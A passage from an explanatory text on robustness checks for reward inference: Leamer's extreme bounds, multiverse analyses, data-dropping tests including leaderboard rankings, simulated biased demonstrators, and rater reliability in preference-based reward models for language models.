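The modeller also picks which assumptions to vary. Jørgensen calls the practice somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the researcher's own view of what might matter. Readers with a different view cannot work out what their own assumptions would imply. For example, someone who thinks this person's γ is 0.99 learns little from a refit at 0.96.

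Refitting the model for every combination of assumed values soon becomes impractical. Oswald's model of home ownership has eight assumed parameters. Trying three values of each would require 6,561 fits, or about 18 years of computing at one day per fit. Changing one parameter at a time would take only 16 extra fits, but it would miss conclusions that reverse only when several parameters change together, which a breakdown frontier shows.

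The time and effort needed to refit a model are becoming a weaker reason not to do it. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rework the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. In 496 of them, it made a calculation more than ten times faster. But *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that easier refitting with coding agents also gives researchers more room for hidden choices, since someone can try hundreds of models and report one. The paper proposes logging the whole search and then testing the result on held-out data. A log would also help readers of a reward model, but held-out choices cannot separate the rival assumptions in the running example.

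### Keeping the old estimates

According to Jørgensen, modellers who check how sensitive policy predictions are to an assumption most often change the assumption but keep the old estimates. In his savings application, this shortcut exaggerated the effect of the interest rate.

In the running example, skipping the refit instead hides the decision's dependence on the assumed γ. If the modeller keeps r at 3.34 and changes the assumed γ to 0.99, the delayed option is still worth 3.02, because the system applies its own discount factor to r, and the decision does not change. A full refit lowers r to 2.21 and reverses the decision. The modeller could have spotted the mistake, because with r = 3.34 and γ = 0.99 the model predicts that the person waits 88% of the time, but they actually wait 73.1%.

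### Leamer's case for systematic checks

In "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" (1983), the economist Edward Leamer argued that his colleagues should examine their assumptions far more systematically. *The importance of measurement and how you can draw ridiculous conclusions* (2024) quotes one of his illustrations. A roomful of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers, and the average is 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Three more roomfuls would halve the standard error but would not reduce the errors that all the rulers share. Leamer advised looking for other kinds of evidence once sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty about the model.

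In 1985 Edward Leamer proposed a standard for judging whether a conclusion is sturdy. The researcher chooses a range of alternative assumptions and finds the range of estimates they produce. The conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the range of estimates is narrow enough to be useful.

Leamer's method, extreme bounds analysis, applies this standard to regression. The researcher names one coefficient of interest and a list of doubtful control variables, then finds the largest and smallest values the coefficient can take under any linear restrictions on the coefficients of the doubtful variables. If the range between these values is wide or includes zero, the result is fragile. Leamer applied the method to 1950 murder rates in US states and concluded that the evidence that executions deter murder was too fragile to rely on.

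Critics objected to both the novelty and the restrictions. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, a discussion paper, shows that the bounds are simply functions of the F-statistic, the standard test of whether the doubtful variables matter jointly. Let b₁ be the coefficient with all q doubtful variables included and b₀ the coefficient with none, and let v₁ and v₀ be their sampling variances, using the same error variance for both. The bounds are

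(b₀ + b₁)/2 ± ½√[qF(v₁ − v₀)].

Everything in this formula comes from two ordinary regressions. A confidence interval keeps narrowing as data accumulate, but these bounds settle at a fixed distance apart, as in Leamer's coin example. This happens because F grows about as fast as the variances shrink.

The objection to the restrictions is harder to answer. McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985) called them highly arbitrary because the extreme values may come from combinations of variables that no researcher would defend. In *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis*, Ehrlich and Liu applied extreme bounds analysis to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education to show what they saw as the method's inherent flaws.

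McAleer and colleagues preferred to start from a general model, simplify it and then test the result rigorously. That advice works only where there is enough data to distinguish good models from bad ones. Angrist and Pischke wrote in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* that sensitivity analysis had had a "salutary but not a revolutionary effect". They gave more credit to better research designs, typically real or natural experiments. Builders who can choose what to ask people can also improve their designs, for example by offering the prize after several different delays.

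### Running every defensible model

Behavioural scientists later revived Leamer's idea in a less extreme form. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for each decision, fits the model under every combination and reports all the results. A specification curve displays these results in order of size and shows which choices produced each one. Including only defensible models answers the complaint about bizarre restrictions, but somebody still has to decide which models are defensible.

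The table that introduced the running example already holds nine such refits, with r running from 1.66 to 8.60. Multiplying each estimate by 0.99¹⁰ gives the value of the delayed option to the system:

| | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 7.78 | 4.53 | 3.00 |
| β = 1 | 5.19 | 3.02 | 2.00 |
| β = 2 | 3.89 | 2.27 | 1.50 |

Three of the nine values are below 2.5, so the system takes the immediate option in those cases. The decision to wait is therefore fragile by Leamer's standard. If the immediate option were worth 1.4 instead, the system would wait in all nine cases, and the decision would be sturdy over this range of assumptions.

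Waiting is wrong in three of the nine cells, but this is not a one-in-three chance that waiting is wrong, because the proportion depends on which values of γ are included. Adding columns for γ = 0.91 and 0.92 would make it three in fifteen, while adding 0.97 and 0.98 would make it seven in fifteen. The median also depends on the values included, so the central estimate, 3.34, being the median of the nine is less reassuring than it might look on a specification curve. Every cell fits the data equally well, so any weights have to come from other evidence about the person.

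*A Measure of Robustness to Misspecification* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) summarises such a collection of estimates by its standard deviation. For the nine values of r, this is 2.0, compared with a standard error of 0.12 from 1,000 choices. Athey and Imbens generate their alternative models differently, though: they split the sample by people's characteristics and estimate each part separately. If every part used the same assumed γ, splitting the sample would not test the assumption about discounting.

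Refitting can also change the form of an assumption. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1t) on a reward t periods away. The weight at ten periods is 0.5, so with β = 1 the estimate is r = 2/0.5 = 4. The delayed option is then worth 3.62 to the system, so it waits. Exponential discounting at γ = 0.933 gives the same weight at ten periods and the same r. At a delay of twenty periods, however, the hyperbolic model would predict that the person waits 58% of the time, and the exponential model 50%.

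### How often published results survive

Large projects have now measured how much economists' results change when other researchers choose how to analyse the data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) reports re-analyses of 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, 79 of them in economics. All the articles came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Small teams, many working at one-day events, usually chose an article from a shortlist, reran the code and then tried alternative analyses they thought reasonable.

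The teams could reproduce the published numbers about 85% of the time. When they changed the analysis but kept the data, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign (71% in economics). The rate varied with the type of change:

| What the re-analysts changed | Estimates that stayed significant, same sign |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% |
| Estimation method | 76% |
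| Sample, for example by excluding outliers | 64% |
| Definition of the outcome | 45% |

The last figure is the least certain because only 96 re-analyses changed the definition of the outcome. Only 3.6% of the articles kept all their significant results, but just three lost all of them. The median effect was 99% of its original size, so many of the lost results probably fell just short of the threshold for significance.

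Brodeur and colleagues think their overall results may be optimistic, because the journals they studied enforce unusually strict rules on sharing and the more experienced teams found less robustness.

*Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research newsletter, summarises a second project, which compared effect sizes as well as conclusions. Aczel and colleagues had more than 450 researchers re-analyse 100 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The re-analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time and the opposite one 2% of the time. But only 34% of their estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49. For a reward model, the size of an effect often matters more than its sign, because a system has to trade one thing off against another.

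Giving researchers the same instructions doesn't necessarily bring their results closer together. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Pörtner) reports on 146 teams that estimated the same causal effect. A shared research design reduced agreement, partly because some teams failed to follow it. Restricting how teams cleaned and prepared the data improved agreement. The variation between teams was often about as large as sampling error. If the two are independent, the total spread is about 40% wider than the standard error alone suggests.

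A builder can't use these figures to estimate how often a reward model would pass such checks. Most of the re-analysed studies were regressions on observational data, where the alternatives were choices such as different controls. Few probably involved an assumption, such as γ, that the data cannot test at all. In the running example, the spread across refits is about 17 times the standard error.

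### Dropping a small share of the data

A modeller can also keep the assumptions and change the data. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask whether removing a small share of the observations, chosen to have the largest effect, would reverse a conclusion. They ask this because the people in a study always differ somewhat from the people a policy will affect. Raters likewise differ from users. Gelman (2026), in *15 new articles on statistical workflow*, announced a special issue in which the paper has since appeared in two parts.

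Checking every subset is impractical. With 400 observations, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and refitting the model for each would take 33 years at one second per fit. Broderick and colleagues instead give each observation a weight of 1 and calculate the derivative of the result with respect to each weight. This works like a local sensitivity measure, with the weights as the assumed parameters. They use the derivatives to find the observations whose removal should weaken the conclusion most, remove them and refit the model once. If the refit reverses the conclusion, the conclusion is certainly fragile. If it doesn't, removing a different subset might still reverse it. *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* shows that many approximations of this kind miss real fragility even in ordinary linear regression.

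In a sample of 1,000 choices from the running example, 731 are to wait. The derivative predicts that removing 252 of these would change the system's decision. The true number is 214, because each removal has a larger effect as fewer choices remain. Both numbers are more than a fifth of the data, so the decision easily passes this data-dropping check. But raising γ from 0.95 to 0.97 reverses the decision, so passing such a check is no evidence that the behavioural assumptions are harmless.

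Some published results depend on a very small part of their data. In a study of small loans in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found that removing a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. Other results they examined held when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed. Schwartz and colleagues ran a similar check on 1,908 articles and found that in 963 of them, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An article can be among the 963 without having fragile conclusions, since it may report many estimates, and one close to zero can easily double.

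A larger sample does not solve this problem. Suppose individual results follow a normal distribution and the average effect is 0.025 standard deviations. Removing the highest 1% of results lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, which makes it negative. With a million observations, the original average would be 25 standard errors above zero, and removing 1% would still reverse its sign. The reversal depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between individuals, and that variation does not shrink as the sample grows. Broderick and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep such results but to be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

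### Rankings that depend on two votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the check to leaderboards that rank language models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. On one of these leaderboards, Chatbot Arena, people submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

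Huang and colleagues test whether removing votes can change the top model, starting with its closest rival. They estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two models' scores, remove the most influential votes and refit all the scores. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed to change the top model |
|---|---|---|
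| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are more robust because the benchmark uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench also ranks only six models, and they find that rankings are more robust where scores are further apart, so the comparison doesn't show which of these factors explains the difference. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both previews of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Swapping their ranks would make little difference to a user, but it would matter to anyone who treats first place as proof of a better model.

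The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it from second place to first. Such votes have a strong influence partly because of the noise assumption. If the Bradley–Terry model gives an upset a probability of 1%, that upset pulls on the gap between the two scores with a strength of 0.99, or 1 minus the probability. If the modeller allowed for 10% random answers, the strength would be only 0.15. A builder who finds that a few votes control a result can refit the model with random answers allowed, to see whether the result depends on the votes themselves or on how the model treats mistakes.

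## Experiments with demonstrators whose biases are known

Refitting a model under different assumptions shows how much its results vary, but not which result is right, because nobody knows the person's true reward. Researchers therefore choose a reward and simulate a person who pursues it with a known bias, such as short-sightedness. They then infer a reward from the simulated behaviour under the standard assumptions and compare it with the one they chose.

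In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people rather than recruiting volunteers because experimenters can't choose a volunteer's biases and can't check an inferred reward against the volunteer's real one. They would have to infer the real reward too, using assumptions of their own.

The running example can serve as a small experiment of this kind. Suppose the true reward is r = 3.34, and the simulated person has β = 1 but discounts at γ = 0.90. They wait 54% of the time. A modeller who assumes γ = 0.95 infers r = 1.95, which is too low by 1.40. The system then values the delayed option at 1.76 and takes the immediate one worth 2.5, although waiting is worth 3.02, so the regret is 0.52. If the immediate option were worth 1.5, the system would wait and the regret would be zero, even though the error in r would be just as large.

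### Rewards improve as the behavioural model improves

Hong and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward gets steadily better as the assumed behaviour approaches the true behaviour, which their theorem predicts under its assumptions. They began with three 8 × 4 grids, each containing walls, lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer "waypoint" worth 1. A move goes in an unintended direction 30% of the time, so the trip to the goal is risky. The modeller knows everything except the value of the goal.

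The experiments covered two biases. Short-sighted demonstrators discount the future too heavily and tend to settle for the waypoint. Overconfident demonstrators underestimate the chance of slipping and head for the goal when the waypoint would be safer. In both cases, the modeller assumed a noisy but unbiased demonstrator. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour, and small divergences produced small errors.

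The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The modeller had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the demonstrator flew. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. Each estimate used 10,000 observations, and Hong and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times.

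Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then built a series of behavioural models that copied the human policy with probability α and played almost perfectly otherwise. As α rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could make the estimate badly wrong.

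These experiments are reassuring, but only about a narrow case. The unknown reward was always a single number, and the modeller searched only a limited range for it. In the grids this range was 1 to 4, so the estimate for a goal worth 3 could not be off by more than 2. Hong and colleagues also assumed, as in their theorem, that only one reward fits the data.

The human experiment is also limited because every increase in α moved the assumed model directly towards the policy that generated the data. A builder improving a behavioural model doesn't know that policy, and may improve the model's predictions by adding the wrong bias.

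### Options the person never considered

A modeller who understands how people choose can still be wrong about which options they are choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

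The same mistake could affect the running example if the person sometimes overlooks the immediate option and waits by default. If this happens on 20% of occasions, they choose to wait on only 66% of the other occasions, and r falls from 3.34 to 2.81. If it happens on more than about 21% of occasions, the system should take the option worth 2.5 instead of waiting.

Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrators crossing four 20 × 20 grids that contained lava. The modeller inferred how much each demonstrator disliked lava and extra steps. The demonstrator picked the best route from one set, but the modeller assumed a different set. Regret here is the loss compared with a modeller who knew the correct set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

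| Routes the modeller assumes the person considered | Did the person consider the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The large mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. Each row has 24 cases, and the worst one in the last row had a regret of 24.7, about half of the row's total regret. Such cases can occur when the person's choice is the worst of all the routes the modeller considers. For example, suppose a person knows only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the modeller believes they turned down several shorter routes with less lava, it will seem that they prefer long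 routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that builders err towards assuming too many options, which makes such reversals less likely but is not always safe. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the place to finish, so they considered only routes that ended there. The modeller also allowed for one route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this addition produced a regret of 0.67.

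The problem remains as researchers combine more kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, and has to assume a set of options for each.

People can also overlook hazards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated drivers who attend to only some of the objects on a road and plan as if the others did not exist. The drivers choose what to attend to by weighing the improvement to their plan against the effort of keeping more objects in mind. Each driver also has habits that make certain objects easier or harder to notice. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may not look out for ice.

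In one scenario, reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with full attention avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses only the first patch, and one with a strong habit crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. A modeller who assumes full attention would have to attribute the second crossing to random error or to a small penalty for crashing.

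Banerjee and colleagues then reversed the usual problem by giving the modeller the true rewards and having it infer the habits. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different combinations of three habits, and recorded 125 trips by each driver across 25 scenarios. The modeller inferred a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. Hitting a cone lost the driver only 10 points. When an object is dangerous enough, the value of noticing it outweighs the habit, so the habit rarely shows in behaviour. A builder may therefore find a bias hardest to measure in the situations where it would do the most harm.

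They also applied the method to real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings made by self-driving cars. The drivers in these scenes were again simulated, so the experiment shows that the method scales up but doesn't show that people's attention works this way.

### Biases that reveal more about a person

Chan and colleagues tested whether a perfectly rational person is the easiest to learn from, using eight departures from rationality, including random error, optimism, loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and two forms of short-sightedness. They created 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 possible rewards. They observed up to 30 actions at a time and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each reward.

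They scored each inference by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Ignoring the data and treating all 64 rewards as equally likely gives a log loss of log 64, or 4.16, so an inference with a higher loss is worse than one that ignores the data.

When the modeller knew the demonstrator's exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion could, at some strength, make inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational demonstrator. This happens because rational people who want different things often behave identically. In one small grid, a rational demonstrator always walks around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards. A short-sighted one goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so the modeller can tell whether it has any value.

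A simulation of a car merging into traffic gave a similar result. With four possible rewards, a modeller who learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the log loss was 1.38. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.69, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

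The benefit depends on modelling the bias. When the modeller instead assumed logit noise with β = 10 and no bias, inference became much worse, and in some cases worse than ignoring the data. The modeller often avoided most of this damage by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, or by assuming one form of short-sightedness when the demonstrator had the other. The two forms were discounting too heavily and planning only a few steps ahead. This is encouraging for builders, who may have good evidence that people are short-sighted without knowing exactly how much.

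### Treating bias as noise

Some of the damage in Chan and colleagues' experiments may come from the high value of β. Under the logit rule, the probability that a person chooses an option that is worse by 2 units is 12% at β = 1, but only about two in a billion at β = 10. A modeller who assumes β = 10 will therefore almost rule out the true reward after one such mistake.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked whether estimating β would help. They used 10 × 10 grids with squares of four colours, and the modeller had to infer what each colour was worth. They first told the simulated person which colours to value and estimated β from 20 responses, then inferred an unknown reward from only five responses. They did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop a robot.

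When people made many random errors, the estimated β led to much better rewards than the usual default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true β. Overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues advise builders who can't estimate β well to choose a low value.

Estimating β also helped with some biases that the logit rule doesn't describe. In one test, the simulated person was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments of an experience. The table shows regret on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than acting at random.

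| What the modeller assumes | Regret |
|---|---|
| β = 1, no bias | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Estimated β, no bias | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| The true biases | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

The person's random errors followed β = 1, but estimating β still helped, apparently because a lower value led the modeller to draw weaker conclusions from behaviour it could not explain. Steinhardt and Evans had shown that a wrong assumption about discounting can make a person look too random, and here that mistake was useful. When the bias was optimism, the estimated β was no better than the default.

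These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong positive β is harmless, because the theorem relies on rescaling the reward and Ghosal and colleagues gave every candidate reward the same overall size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that an error in β merely rescales the reward as long as the rescaled reward stays within the modeller's size limit. The theorem also concerns complete knowledge of behaviour, while Ghosal and colleagues had five responses.

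Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, and knew the true reward because they told each person what every colour was worth. Participants steered a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they did nothing, but had unlimited time to compare pairs of routes. For each of five rewards, the modeller estimated β from the other four. These estimates improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not detectably for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the modeller could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Seven people is a small sample, and the 35 trials they supplied are not fully independent.

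Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, extended the idea to language models by giving each comparison its own β. They paired a correct answer with a biased one for questions designed to trigger biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The larger of their two datasets has 30,000 questions. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one.

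No single positive β can correct for this, because the Bradley–Terry model always gives the more popular answer the higher score. Horter and colleagues therefore had a language model estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspicious ones. The derivative of the training loss shows that, for a single pair of answers with three biased votes to one correct vote, the correct answer gets the higher score once β for the biased votes is less than a third of β for the correct vote.

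They report that the resulting models chose biased answers significantly less often, even when biased preferences dominated the training data, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they tuned the method on questions with known answers, including 20 examples of each bias used to correct the judge's mistakes. Builders don't have known answers when raters compare, say, two pieces of advice. *ABC-Align* (2026) avoids this problem in a synthetic test by generating comparisons from a known reward with 20 weights and adding a bias of adjustable strength.

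### Learning the bias from data

Instead of choosing a behavioural model, a builder could try training a neural network to imitate how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator: a perfect planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and planners who were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. They also simulated a version of each that made random errors when choosing actions.

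The experiments used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. In one method, the network used 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn how the demonstrator plans, then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In another, the network had no known rewards and started as a nearly perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a robot would earn using the inferred rewards, averaged over the six kinds of demonstrator.

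| Model of the demonstrator | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to plan with logit noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that started near-perfect and adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for a perfect planner | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias gave the best results overall, but the network planned imprecisely. For a perfect demonstrator, the exact calculation reached 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learning methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

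The table also shows that the noise assumption mattered more than the bias. The exact calculation earned 96% or more from both kinds of hyperbolic discounter, despite assuming they were perfect planners. It earned only 9% from an unbiased demonstrator who made random errors. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even by a roundabout route, and a robot needs little other information in these grids. Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator would probably do more harm in tasks that require trade-offs between several goals.

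In a further test, the network began with no assumption that the demonstrator plans well, and learned the planner and the rewards together. For a perfect demonstrator, the results were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new grids | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Network that started near-perfect | 64% | 89% |
| Exact calculation for a perfect planner | 26% | 98% |

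The method that best predicted behaviour inferred almost worthless rewards, so a builder who chose among these methods by held-out accuracy would have picked the worst one. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which makes low accuracy less meaningful but doesn't explain why ranking the methods by accuracy reverses their ranking by reward quality. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof explains the reversal by showing that a learner free to change both the planner and the reward can predict well with the wrong pair.

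Researchers may also infer biases that don't exist. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated unbiased learners who used Bayes' rule to work out which of two options paid better, then fitted a standard psychological model in which people learn at constant rates. The fitted model showed the same biases that psychologists have reported in people, including a tendency to learn more from evidence that confirms earlier choices. Bayesian learners adjust their beliefs less and less as evidence accumulates, and fitting a model with constant rates can make this look like bias.

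### Why the experiments look safer than the proofs

Skalse and Abate proved that any error in γ removes all useful guarantees about the reward, but Hong and colleagues found that small errors in γ did little harm. Much of this difference comes from the size of the reward class. Hong and colleagues used a reward with one free parameter, Freedman and colleagues used two, Chan and colleagues used three in their random environments, and Ghosal and colleagues used four. Reward classes this small don't include the large, offsetting rewards that the proof needs.

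Inference can still go wrong when the class is small. One of Ghosal and colleagues' tests used an extremely short-sighted demonstrator, with γ = 0.1. The logit rule matched its behaviour almost perfectly, but the inferred rewards were worse than those from the true model. The demonstrator cared so little about the future that nearly every candidate reward fitted equally well.

Shah and colleagues used a much larger class, with a separate reward for each of the 196 squares. The exact calculation still did well when demonstrators made no random errors. But they judged a reward only by the best plan it produced in a grid, while Skalse and Abate's measure covers how a reward ranks every possible plan, including those that would matter if the environment changed.

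Inferred rewards can be poor even when the behavioural model is correct and fits well. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods in a simulation of treatment decisions where the true reward is known. Both estimated the action values with an average squared error of 0.083, but their squared errors in the reward were 4.76 and 18.62. Both used "no treatment" as the anchor action, and any error in its value carried over to the inferred reward for every other action.

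A small reward class can also make a wrong assumption easier to notice. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, no candidate reward fitted the behaviour well at some strengths of optimism, so a builder could tell that something was wrong. By contrast, *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that if all raters share a bias towards some feature of a response, a flexible reward model can absorb it completely, so that only differences between raters can be detected.

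None of these experiments keeps the bias fixed while enlarging the reward class, which would be the most direct test. This test can be done by hand in the running example, where the person still discounts at γ = 0.90 and waits 54% of the time. If r is the only unknown, correcting the assumed γ from 0.95 to 0.90 moves the estimate from 1.95 to the true value of 3.34. Suppose waiting may also bring a payoff after five periods, worth anything from −1 to 1. At γ = 0.95, every r from 0.65 to 3.24 fits the choices. At the correct γ, the range is 1.65 to 5.03, which includes the true value but is wider than the range at γ = 0.95.

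## Evidence from preference comparisons used to train language models

The rewards in most of those simulations had only a few unknown numbers, whereas a chatbot's reward model can score any reply to any prompt, and its builders fit it to comparisons from hundreds or thousands of people. The behavioural assumptions also differ. The rationality assumption is now about how reliable each rater is. The noise assumption is now the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the shape of people's errors and assumes that everyone's answers reflect the same set of rewards. Discounting applies only when raters judge part of a longer task rather than a single reply.

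### Raters who differ in reliability

If every rater has the same β, assuming the wrong value only rescales the scores, as Skalse and Abate's theorem implies. If raters differ, the ranking itself can change. Suppose response C is worth 0, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. A careful rater with β = 2 compares A with C and chooses A with log-odds of 2 × 1 = 2, or 88% of the time. A hasty rater with β = 0.5 compares B with C and chooses B with log-odds of 0.5 × 2 = 1, or 73% of the time. A modeller who assumes β = 1 for both will infer that A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, although both raters prefer B. The model fits all the answers exactly, so more data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. If both raters judged every pair equally often, the inferred ranking would be correct.

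The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. After fitting a reward model, developers usually train the language model to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If the penalty is λ per nat of KL divergence, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r/λ).

Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving λ. The table shows the results when λ = 1, the starting model produces A, B and C equally often, and the modeller always assumes β = 1.

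| Raters' true β | Inferred rewards of A and B | Share of A after training | Share of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 1 and 2 | 24% | 67% |
| 2 for both | 2 and 4 | 12% | 87% |
| 0.5 for both | 0.5 and 1 | 31% | 51% |
| 2 for A against C, 0.5 for B against C | 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% |

A builder can cancel the effect of a wrong common β by deciding in advance how far the language model may drift and adjusting λ until it drifts that far. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that the scale of the reward then does not matter. No value of λ can fix the problem in the last row, and a single λ cannot correct for differences in rater consistency between prompts. If raters answer more consistently about arithmetic than about poetry, the inferred reward gaps will be larger for arithmetic, and training will change the model's arithmetic answers more,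 even if people care equally about both.

Real raters use scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people from PRISM, a public dataset in which participants score chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Raj modelled each person's scores as a shared reward times a personal multiplier, plus a personal constant. The multiplier plays a role similar to β. Most people had supplied few scores, so Raj pulled each person's estimates towards the average, more strongly when they were noisy. Compared with using one multiplier and one constant for everybody, this reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two replies scores higher.

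Most of Raj's improvement came from the constants, which cancel when one person compares two replies. Differences in the multiples, the part that bears on β, contributed less but may matter once training begins. In one test, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed after the language model had drifted by 1 nat, while training on the corrected reward did not. However, the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama-based reward models that Raj had trained to score coherence. Grouping raters by background would not replace the correction. Of six characteristics, including age and education, only gender had a detectable relationship with how people used the scale, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in the constants.

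Reliability can also vary from one answer to the next. Horter and colleagues, who lower β for choices that look biased, calculate it as

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability of bias. The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must look before it loses influence, and k sets how abruptly it does so. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. D depends on the answer the rater chose as well as on the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps their full influence.

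Horter and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated votes and tested it on 2,900 held-out questions. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% correctly.

| Biased votes per correct vote | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When there were three biased votes for every correct one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a β of 1, and neither did random values. The benefit came from choosing the right comparisons in which to lower β.

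### Pooling people who disagree

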